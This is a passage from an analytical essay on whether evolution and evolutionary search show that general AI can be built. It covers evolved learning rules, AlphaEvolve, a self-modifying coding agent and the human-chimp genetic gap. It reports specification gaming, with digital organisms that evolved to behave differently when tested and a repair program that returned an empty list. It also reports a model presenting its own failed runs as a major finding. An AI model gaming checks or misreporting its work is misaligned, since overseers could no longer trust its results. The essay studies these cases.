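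- Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in 1994 and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snakelike movement. At first he got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over, and some of them somersaulted to go further.
- GenProg is a program that evolves repairs for faulty software and scores them by the number of tests they pass. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order.
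- Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster than their parents. Replication rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs that he always used in the test.

These cases make it less certain that selecting for intelligence directly would save as much computing as Shulman and Bostrom hope. A short test of intelligence saves computing only if candidates cannot pass it without being intelligent. Natural selection does not have this problem, because any way of leaving descendants counts as success.

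### Searching for ways to learn

Evolution produced brains that learn, and researchers have tried to imitate this by searching for learning algorithms. An early landmark was *AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google. They represented a learning algorithm as a program with one part that prepares the memory, one that makes predictions, and one that changes the memory after each example. The search began with a population of empty programs, and random mutations inserted, deleted or altered basic mathematical operations.

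Good programs were extremely rare, sometimes as few as one in 10<sup>12</sup> even for a trivial task. A processor core testing about 10,000 programs a second would need about three years to find one by chance. Evolutionary search did much better, and went on to discover small neural networks that learned by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces error. On simple image-recognition tasks, it also rediscovered several refinements. The search therefore found real principles of learning with very little guidance, but none that were new to researchers.

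Later work has gone beyond what people knew, but with a different kind of search. This work is in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards, such as points in a video game. A learning rule determines how the agent changes after each experience. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a computer search that found a complete learning rule in toy environments. Agents that used the rule could then learn Atari games reasonably well.

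Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published a much stronger rule in *Nature*. Their rule was a neural network with random initial parameters, so at first it changed the agents in random ways. Hundreds of agents then learned in parallel, each in its own environment. The system repeatedly calculated which small change to the rule would improve the agents' performance and made that change, so it used gradient descent rather than blind variation.

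The first version, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. The survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later updated to include this work, lists its score on those games as 13.86, higher than that of MuZero, a well-known human-designed system. The usual scale for these games sets random play at 0 and a human player at 1. Without modification, the rule also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games that the search had not used. Oh and colleagues found that adding more varied and complex environments improved the rules.

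People supplied the games, the rewards, the design of the agents and the form that a rule could take. In a commentary on the work, Lehman (2025) calls the choice of that form the main conceptual advance. The space of possible rules had to be large enough to contain new ideas but smooth enough to search, and widening it further would take new human insight. He also thinks that a single series of small improvements is unlikely to lead to boundless innovation. Natural selection also works through small steps, so they can't be the obstacle on their own, but it follows many branches at once and can change the form of the organisms it works on.

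### Language models as the source of variation

Since about 2023, many systems have kept evolution's selection step but replaced random mutation with a language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text and code. The best known is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The user writes a simple starting program and another that scores candidates, and can add equations or research papers as background. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and gives it to the language model, along with other attempts and their scores. The model generates an edit, the scoring program tests the result, and the new version is added to the database.

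AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, previously the best known for this case, takes 49. Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known constructions for about 75% of them and found better ones for about 20%. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres and sped up the training of the language model it runs on.

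FunSearch, an earlier system from the same company, needed millions of suggestions from its language model, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. This suggests that better-informed changes can reduce the number of candidates about a thousandfold, though the two systems differ in other ways. AlphaEvolve can also use more computing on each candidate, since tests that take about 100 hours of computing are practical. Counting candidates also leaves out the computing used to train the language model.

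The mathematical follow-up *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as "mutating" the better programs. The word is misleading if it suggests blind variation, as in biology, where mutations arise without regard to the problem the organism faces. One example prompt in the AlphaEvolve paper asks for an idea "inspired by your expert knowledge of optimization and machine learning". The model responds by adding a standard safeguard against overfitting and explains why it should help.

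Human users also contribute more knowledge than the short list of inputs suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. The method is no longer confined to one company. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

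The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to the software that does the searching. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that doing so would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested each change instead. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent rewrites its own software, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks and archives every version that can still edit code.

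Any agent in the archive can become a parent, with a probability proportional to

1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks begins with a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth begins with about 0.05. After nine working offspring, the better agent's weight also falls to 0.05. The search therefore returns to mediocre agents that it has hardly explored.

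After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents had acquired finer tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system, and tested all of them on a second set of tasks called Polyglot:

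| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Only the best agent so far becomes a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive clearly mattered. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents, much as the path to EQU in Avida went through harmful mutations. The comparison with the weaker versions isn't entirely even, because two of them cost only about $10,000 to run. Some of the gain also came from choosing agents that did well on the tasks in the test. On the whole of Polyglot, the best agent scored 30.7% rather than 38.0%, still more than twice the original agent's 14.2%. The improvements also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved software raised the SWE-bench score from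 19% to 59.5%.

People wrote the first agent, the prompts, the tests and the rules for choosing parents, and the language model never changed. Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by their whole line of descendants rather than only by their own scores. In Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure for making modifications can also be modified. Researchers have also returned to searching for learning rules, using language models instead of gradients. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches among executable rules but fixes the agent's neural network, optimiser and training loop in advance.

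### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch doubts that results like these show evolution happening in a computer. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he imagines a researcher who evolves a program that makes a robot walk. The researcher has already designed the robot, chosen a convenient programming language and decided what to reward. The knowledge in the final program may therefore have come from the researcher, and the search may have only adjusted the details. Deutsch thinks a fair test would remove this help and start evolution from random instructions.

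Researchers in the field agree that they have to build a lot into these systems. In an interview with Emil Rijcken, Guszti Eiben, a pioneer of evolutionary computing, says that people should specify the genetic language, how candidates mutate and combine, the fitness function and the conditions for reproduction. The systems described here differ greatly in how much else people specified.

| System | Starting point | Source of changes | What the search added |
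|---|---|---|---|
| Avida | Hand-written program that copies itself | Random errors | Many different programs for EQU |
| AutoML-Zero | Empty programs | Random mutations | Known learning methods |
| Disco57 | Random neural network | Gradient descent | A better learning rule |
| AlphaEvolve | Simple working program | Language model | New mathematical constructions |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Working coding agent | Language model | Better tools and procedures |

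In Avida, the researchers supplied the reward for EQU and a language with one built-in logic instruction, but not the solutions. In the population they traced, 27 of the 35 instructions EQU needed had arisen by mutation. Other populations reached EQU with different programs, which depended on 17 to 43 instructions. Random variation and selection therefore created some knowledge, though only as much as there is in a program the researchers could write themselves.

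AutoML-Zero comes closest to passing Deutsch's test, because its programs started empty and its mutations were random. Deutsch could still object that people who understood machine learning had chosen the operations and divided the program into parts for predicting and learning. Those choices were a real help, but the search still had to find a learning method. The surprises that Lehman and colleagues collected also count against the idea that search only returns what programmers put in, since GenProg's programmers had not thought of the empty list. But exploiting a flaw in a test takes much less knowledge than the abilities Deutsch has in mind.

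The systems with language models fail his test by design, because their changes come from a model trained on human writing. They can still discover things nobody had written down, such as the method with 48 multiplications. It is harder to tell how much the evolutionary part contributes. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four such systems on 16 problems in mathematics and programming, with 100 rounds of changes each.

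The most common changes only adjusted numerical settings. To see how much this tuning could explain, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their settings with a standard method, using 24 tests for each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the full run, so the later rounds on these problems had achieved little that ordinary tuning could not. On one geometry problem, the full run reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an earlier program reached 0.886.

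This agrees with Deutsch's suspicion that search mostly adjusts details, but only for the later part of a run. Tuning started from programs whose structure had already changed, and structural changes were more likely than most to improve the score. The researchers also reran the exact prompts that had produced 36 breakthroughs. The language model almost never produced the same program again, but a typical new attempt recovered 76% of the original score. The model could therefore achieve much of each breakthrough once it had seen the right earlier attempts, which the selection process had supplied.

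Deutsch's objection is therefore strongest against the most impressive results. Because they draw on so much existing knowledge, they are poor evidence that people could reach general intelligence by blind search. Avida and AutoML-Zero are less open to the objection, but they produced much simpler things. But an engineer who only wants a working machine has no reason to avoid existing knowledge, and can use search to add to it.

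### Why progress levels off

Life on Earth has produced new kinds of organism for billions of years, but evolution in a computer typically makes progress for a while and then slows or stops. Researchers call the missing ability open-endedness, a concept from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media. Zhang and colleagues cite Edward Hughes and colleagues, who define a system as open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable. A stream of random numbers would not qualify, because each number is new but the stream contains nothing to learn.

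One cause of stagnation is that the rewards run out. Avida rewarded each organism once for each of nine functions. The population that Lenski and colleagues traced was performing all nine by step 306 of 344, and after that it could gain only by copying itself more efficiently. In nature, unlike in a computer world with a fixed list of rewards, organisms keep creating new opportunities. As Lehman and colleagues point out, a new species can be food for a predator, a host for a parasite or a partner for another species.

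Search can also get stuck long before it has collected all the available rewards. It may discard candidates that look poor but would lead to something better, which is why the Darwin Gödel Machine did so much worse without its archive. It may also repeat earlier work. Pelleriti and colleagues found that in a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the system added were exact copies of lines it had deleted. This share rose during the search in 118 of the 121 runs. On the programming problems, half of the runs stopped improving by about the midpoint.

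A higher score can also come from overfitting rather than real progress. When Pelleriti and colleagues retested the programs on hidden cases, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden cases, while a rival gained 1,606.

The simplest proposed remedies are to keep an archive of varied candidates, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and to stop the search from repeating changes it has already discarded. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tasks could evolve together with the agents, so that the agents never run out of problems. Other remedies let the search change its own methods. Hyperagents do this, and EvoX, one of the four systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, adapts its strategy during a run. These proposals resemble Watson's idea that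 natural evolution improved its own ability to evolve.

Eiben proposes evolving physical robots in a real environment, where a "birth clinic" builds the offspring and a "nursery" lets them learn to control their bodies. A real environment is more varied than a list of rewards, but building and training each robot is slow. He told Rijcken that artificial evolution cannot be as wasteful as biological evolution when it has weeks or months instead of millions of years.

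Another approach is to use language models to judge which new candidates are interesting enough to keep, because most are trivial and nobody knows how to write a formula for interest. But this judgement then comes from human writing, as the suggested changes already do. Even if such a system kept innovating for much longer than Avida, we would learn little from it about what blind variation and selection can achieve alone.

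## Does the training of today's AI bear out the argument from evolution?

The training of today's AI bears out one part of the argument from evolution, that people can build highly capable systems without a theory of how thought works. It does not show that blind search can produce intelligence, because engineers designed the training methods and the systems learn largely from human writing. Engineers also rely mainly on gradient descent, which gets far more information from each trial than selection does.

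### How gradient descent differs from selection

A neural network calculates its output from its input and a set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The smallest useful example has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and predicts *a* × *x* + *b*. Suppose the right answer is 7 when *x* is 2. If *a* and *b* both start at 1, the prediction is 3, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16.

Calculus gives the slope of the error for each parameter, which is how fast the error changes as that parameter increases. The slope is 2 × (3 − 7) × 2 = −16 for *a* and 2 × (3 − 7) × 1 = −8 for *b*. Both slopes are negative, so raising either parameter reduces the error, and raising *a* reduces it twice as fast. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small step size, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from the parameter. This raises *a* by 0.8 and *b* by 0.4, and the calculation repeats from the new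 values.

| Step | *a* | *b* | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 0.25 |

Selection would make copies with random changes to *a* and *b* and keep the copies with the smallest errors. That works well enough with two parameters, but in a large network most of any random change goes in directions that hardly affect the error. Making one small random change to all *N* parameters, and keeping it only if it reduces the error, gains on average about 0.4/√*N* as much as a gradient step of the same length. With a trillion parameters, that is about one part in 2.5 million. Trying a thousand random changes and keeping the best one raises the gain only about eightfold.

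Finding the slopes also takes little computation. Backpropagation, the standard procedure, works backwards from the error through the network and finds every slope with about twice the work of making the prediction.

Natural selection does better than this lone searcher, because a population tests many variants at once and sex combines the good ones. In a large population, selection even pushes genes, on average, in roughly the direction of the slope. But it has to infer that direction by which organisms left descendants. Estimates by Kimura and MacKay put the information this provides at between one bit and some thousands of bits per generation. A language model gets an error for every piece of text it tries to predict, and each error yields a slope for every parameter.

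Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly as the parameters change, and a result such as "survived" or "died" gives it no slope to follow. Engineers also have to choose the form of the network and the measure of error before training begins, while evolution could alter the body, the brain and the way genes build both.

Evolution and AI training still have much in common. Both make small improvements to whatever already works, so both need problems where small changes can keep leading to better results. Neither requires anyone to understand the result. An engineer can print out every parameter of a network that recognises trucks and still not know how it does so.

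### The case that training vindicates the argument

In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) answer the objection that nobody can build superhuman AI before understanding intelligence. They write that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it, and that AI developers achieved their recent successes by gradient descent, which doesn't require such understanding either. They allow that understanding may help in practice.

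This is a good reply to Deutsch's claim that people must understand creativity before they can program it. It shows that understanding is not always necessary, though not how far developers can get without it. It is also consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier objection to predicting how much computing people would need from how much evolution used, because here he uses evolution only to show that a process can succeed without insight.

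The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had supplied the historical evidence. As Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, tells it, AI researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, then progress levelled off, and eventually a more general method overtook them by using far more computation. He gives four main cases:

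- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game dismissed this as "brute force".
- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and did better still.
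- In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, and neural networks that learn what to look for have replaced them.

Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that people should build in only the general methods that can find them. Search and learning are the two methods that keep improving with more computation. In 1976, Moravec similarly predicted that ideas would follow from cheap computing.

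These are selected successes, and each depended on some human design. The chess program started with the rules of chess. Sutton himself notes that vision networks use convolution, a built-in design that applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image. He argues that researchers should not program what a mind knows, but he doesn't say they can do without good ideas about how a machine should learn.

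Training also provides evidence free of the observation selection effect, which limits what we can learn from the history of life. We could never have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence had failed to evolve, but we could easily have found that large neural networks learn nothing useful, however long we train them. We should have expected roughly that result if workable designs for intelligence were isolated peaks on a plain, as in the Hard Intelligence scenario. However, the training results concern the landscape of network parameters rather than of genomes, and they count fully as evidence only if the networks improved without help from minds that had already evolved.

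### Who designed the learning algorithm?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that comparing training with evolution gives training credit for work that engineers did. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, distinguishes an outer algorithm, which makes the changes, from the inner algorithm it changes. When developers train a program to play Pac-Man, gradient descent is usually part of the outer algorithm, and the inner algorithm is the trained player. In the evolution of the brain, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain's way of working was the inner one. This similarity leads people to expect that gradient descent will design a general intelligence from scratch, as selection did. Byrnes prefers a different comparison:

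| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that engineers write for the network and its training |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained network behaves |

Evolution wrote the genome, so its counterpart here is the engineers. Byrnes calls this "intelligent design, not evolution".

He expects people to keep this role because automated search suits algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand. A program that labels images fits this description, since it can run thousands of times a second and needs countless details about how things look. A learning algorithm may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but it is simple enough to write by hand because it works by a few principles, such as that something seen once will probably appear again.

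Another difficulty is the time each trial takes. Evolution tested a brain by letting it grow up and learn about the world. Byrnes guesses that an early artificial learner would need at least weeks or months to do the same, and possibly more than a year. At one month each, trials run one after another would give only 120 results in ten years. That might be enough to tune a few settings in a human design, but not to invent a learning algorithm that no programmer would have thought of. Running many trials at once would be faster, but the cost would grow with the number of trials.

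Byrnes also predicts that a learning algorithm found by search would run much more slowly than one designed by people. If the algorithm needed to sort a list and nobody had built in a way to do it, the search would have to construct a sorting procedure from the network's ordinary operations, mostly matrix multiplication. A programmer would use the chip's built-in ability to compare numbers. Byrnes thinks the slowdown could be many orders of magnitude, but it might be small if engineers chose a network whose basic operations were flexible and suited the chip.

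Byrnes's case is weakest on what trained models can learn on their own. Language models can learn a new task from examples in a conversation while their parameters stay fixed, using a procedure that no engineer wrote. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3, the leading language model when he wrote, had some of this ability, but he doubted that such a model could keep building new knowledge without further training. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. Users do not normally retrain these models between games, so gradient descent has probably produced a useful learning method that people did not design, although improving over ten games is still much less than learning a profession.

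Automated search may also take over writing the outer algorithm. In 2021, Byrnes could say that people had invented every familiar learning algorithm. Oh and colleagues have since used gradient descent to find a learning rule, Disco57, but it is only a partial exception because people still chose its form. An AI system that invented new training methods as researchers do would be a full exception.

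*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this. Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access, and asked them to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

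Fable 5 found no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after allowing for its slower training. Sol also seems to have copied the method from earlier work. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still didn't match its result, so they had difficulty carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one.

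This is one task, and AI is changing quickly. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) draw that conclusion from tests of public models by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Models may therefore take over much of the design of learning algorithms. But a model that proposes a new training method draws on what it knows about machine learning, as AlphaEvolve does when it edits a program. If models succeed at this, they will have automated the work of Byrnes's engineers, not replaced it with blind variation and selection.

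### Learning from human writing

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Developers then refine it on examples that people have written or chosen, and use reinforcement learning to reward good answers. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) points out that people shape every stage, since the original text is human, people select the examples, and engineers adjust the mixture of tasks for reinforcement learning. He compares the resulting models to ghosts, imperfect copies distilled from humanity's documents. In an interview quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Karpathy says that "we're not doing training by evolution" but by imitating people and the data they have put on the internet.

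Language models learn from human writing, but evolution had no thinkers to copy. Suppose one extremely improbable step separates human thought from that of apes. Human writing would contain the products of that step, including explanations, plans and proofs, and a model might learn to produce similar things without anyone having to find the step again. The success of language models is therefore much weaker evidence that intelligence was easy to evolve than the same success would be without human data.

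Sutton shares the concern about human data, even though many developers of language models treat his essay as support for their work. Li's *Three thoughts on the bitter lesson* quotes him telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that a language model is "not learning from experience". In Karpathy's summary, Sutton objects that human text is finite, that it carries human biases, and that even using it only as a starting point takes research in the wrong direction. Sutton prefers what Alan Turing called a "child machine", which learns by acting in the world and keeps learning for as long as it runs. His example is the Go program AlphaZero, which learned entirely by playing itself and beat AlphaGo, a program that had started from human games. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company to build agents that learn from experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton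 and Khurram Javed* reports that both consider synthetic training data "a big mistake".

Karpathy agrees that today's models fall short of Sutton's ideal, but he doubts that animals meet it either. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It could not learn this by trying random movements, so its genes must supply most of the ability. Evolution gave animals a good starting point. Developers won't rerun evolution, so they need another way to give models one, and Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution." He also thinks AlphaZero is a poor guide to the real world, because Go is a simple, closed environment.

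Karpathy therefore treats pretraining as a replacement for evolution, while Byrnes treats it as a replacement for childhood. The quantities of information suggest that it replaces some of both. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes, more than 2,500 times as much as the human genome's 750 megabytes. The genome has no room for the facts and vocabulary that a person learns, as Byrnes also emphasises, but a pretrained model has already absorbed many of them. It also starts its later training with abilities that an animal would inherit.

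A defender of the argument from evolution can reply that people depend on human thought too. Nobody who grew up alone would invent calculus. Byrnes observes that early humans had a problem engineers don't have, because sharing ideas was useless unless others listened, and listening was useless unless others shared. If an existing culture makes a thinking machine easier to build, engineers can fairly use it. This is a sound reply to someone who doubts that engineers will succeed, but it doesn't help show that blind search would have succeeded alone, because our ancestors had to create the first culture without one to learn from.

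Models also no longer learn only by imitation. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy describes how developers began to train models extensively on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The models developed strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps, without anyone specifying them. This training resembles natural selection more closely than pretraining does, because it rewards attempts that work, whether or not a person would have written them. But the attempts come from a model that has already learned a great deal of human mathematics. A network with random parameters would practically never produce a correct answer, so rewarding correct answers would be almost useless for training it.

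### What AI could do in late 2026

The most famous achievement of this kind of training so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof line by line, and the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

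The proof shows that a system trained on human writing can help produce something that people had failed to work out for more than 160 years. This refutes the strong version of the objection from human data, that such systems can only repeat what people already know. It does not refute the weaker version, because Claude had learned from centuries of mathematics and had an expert to guide it. For the same reason, the proof is not evidence about what a search could find from a random start.

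Some people also distinguish between solving problems and posing them. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) describes a colleague who dismissed the result because no AI has yet posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström considers this moving the goalposts. He adds that mathematicians take years to recognise a problem as important, while the best models have been able to do independent research for less than a year. That makes it too early to apply the colleague's test fairly, but it leaves open whether the models are good at choosing what to work on.

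Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work provide some evidence about that. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any of the tasks. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on Epoch AI's overall index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

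An earlier round of the tests gives examples of such failures. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models under test too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

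We would expect that pattern from the way developers train the models. A proof checker verifies proofs quickly and reliably, which makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning. Nobody has a comparable checker for whether a research question is worth asking or a chart is easy to read. Natural selection needed no such checker, since survival and reproduction tested every ability an animal used, including its judgement.

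The Epoch AI results also show that engineers have not yet achieved general intelligence. It requires competence in nearly all the domains that people can master, and the models fail every task from one research organisation. These failures don't show that further training won't achieve it. Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt. Mantell and Stewart also report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

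### Which version of the argument gains support

The training of today's AI supports Shulman and Bostrom's argument from problem difficulty, which allows engineers to use any method. Using gradient descent, learning algorithms of their own design and a large part of what humanity has written, engineers have produced systems that help to prove famous conjectures. The training runs took some 14 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's estimate for evolution. Someone who thought in 2010 that human abilities were far beyond any feasible engineering effort should now be much less confident. However, this success mostly supports the argument's conclusion. Engineers could have succeeded even if intelligence was extremely hard to evolve, because the text they used came from the one species known to have evolved it.

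The argument from evolutionary algorithms remains untested, because nobody has run variation and selection on anything like the necessary scale. The success of language models doesn't confirm it, since gradient descent calculates which small changes will reduce error, while blind selection has to find improvements by trial. The models' remaining weaknesses don't count against it either. Even the child machine that Sutton wants would test it only in part. It would learn everything from its own experience instead of from human text, but people would still have written its learning algorithm. A full test would have to begin with random variation, reward only success in a rich environment, and leave the search to produce the learning algorithm.

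## Is human thought different in kind from that of other animals?

Researchers disagree about whether human thought depends on an ability that apes lack or on stronger versions of abilities that apes have. If our ancestors only needed larger brains, engineers who could match an ape's intelligence would be close to matching a person's. If our ancestors needed a new ability, engineers may have to find it too, and their progress up to that point may be a poor guide to how far they still have to go.

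### Deutsch's claim about explanations

David Deutsch makes the strongest claim that human thought is different in kind. In the essay that the Oxford Martin School published, he argues that only people create new explanations, such as the idea that apples fall because space-time is curved. They do it by what the philosopher Karl Popper called conjecture and criticism. Someone notices a problem, guesses at an explanation, looks for faults in it, and changes or replaces it if they find one. Deutsch denies that apes do this, citing Richard Byrne's research on gorillas. As Deutsch reads it, the research shows that apes learn useful behaviour from one another without ever understanding what it is for.

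David Deutsch places the difference between human and animal thought entirely in the program that the brain runs. In a podcast interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he reasons that a person doing mental arithmetic can imitate any computer step by step, so brains and computers can carry out the same computations, and general intelligence in a machine must be possible. But he thinks nobody yet understands, even in principle, what kind of program it would take. Asked what would show progress, he said he would look for a published theory of general intelligence, not a machine. He finds language models useful but calls their direction "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to general intelligence.

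Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, also argues that creativity evolved to help people copy one another, and that only later did they use it to invent things. In his view, a child who watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with kindling has to guess what each action is for in order to copy it. Most first guesses are wrong, so the child must also find and correct the mistakes. As evidence, Deutsch points to hundreds of thousands of years in which technology hardly changed. If creativity had evolved because inventions were useful, each invention should have led quickly to others. He supposes that early societies trained their children so harshly to conform that almost nobody tried anything new.

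The long stagnation fits other explanations equally well, including that early humans were less creative than we are. Experiments also cast doubt on the premise that people cannot copy complex behaviour without understanding it. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless actions. When the box was transparent, so that these actions could be seen to do nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, but the children still copied them. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) asked people to adjust a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster, and passed each person's last attempts on to the next. Over chains of five people the wheels became faster, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve. Some early technology could have developed this way, so it is weaker evidence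 of explanatory thought than Deutsch assumes.

Deutsch expects the usual method of AI, defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, to fail for general intelligence. A person's objectives are themselves ideas, which change as the person thinks, so he sees no fixed test that a developer could use. But in his own history of creativity, natural selection favoured people who were good at copying, and the result was a species that could discover general relativity. If he is right, selection for a narrow goal produced a general ability without anyone having to define it. Developers similarly train language models on a narrow goal, predicting what people write, which rewards a model for working out what people mean. Deutsch could reply that a child has to guess from a few examples, while a model sees so many that it may never need to understand. But then the problem would lie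 in how developers train the models, and they might solve it without a theory of creativity.

He also considers evolving a mind from a virtual population of ape-like programs. He says this would be the most immoral experiment in history because of the suffering it would involve, but he does not call it impossible.

### The genetic difference from chimpanzees

Deutsch suggests that AI researchers may be missing only a single idea. He bases this on the small difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes, which he thinks must contain the instructions for creating explanations. He gives no figures for the size of that difference, but we can estimate it.

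In 2005 the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium reported about 35 million places where a single DNA letter differs between humans and chimpanzees. There are four possible letters, so specifying one takes two bits:

35 million × 2 bits = 70 million bits = 8.75 megabytes

But a list of letters is useless without their positions. Specifying 35 million positions in a genome of three billion letters takes about 7.9 bits each, or another 34 megabytes in total. The list also leaves out stretches of DNA that one species has gained, lost or rearranged. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) covered the highly repetitive regions that earlier comparisons had missed. It found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape's genome had no simple one-to-one match in another species, with humans and chimpanzees near the lower end.

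| Part of the difference | Rough size |
|---|---|
| The changed letters | 9 megabytes |
| Their positions | 34 megabytes |
| DNA without a simple match (12.5% of the genome) | 100 megabytes |

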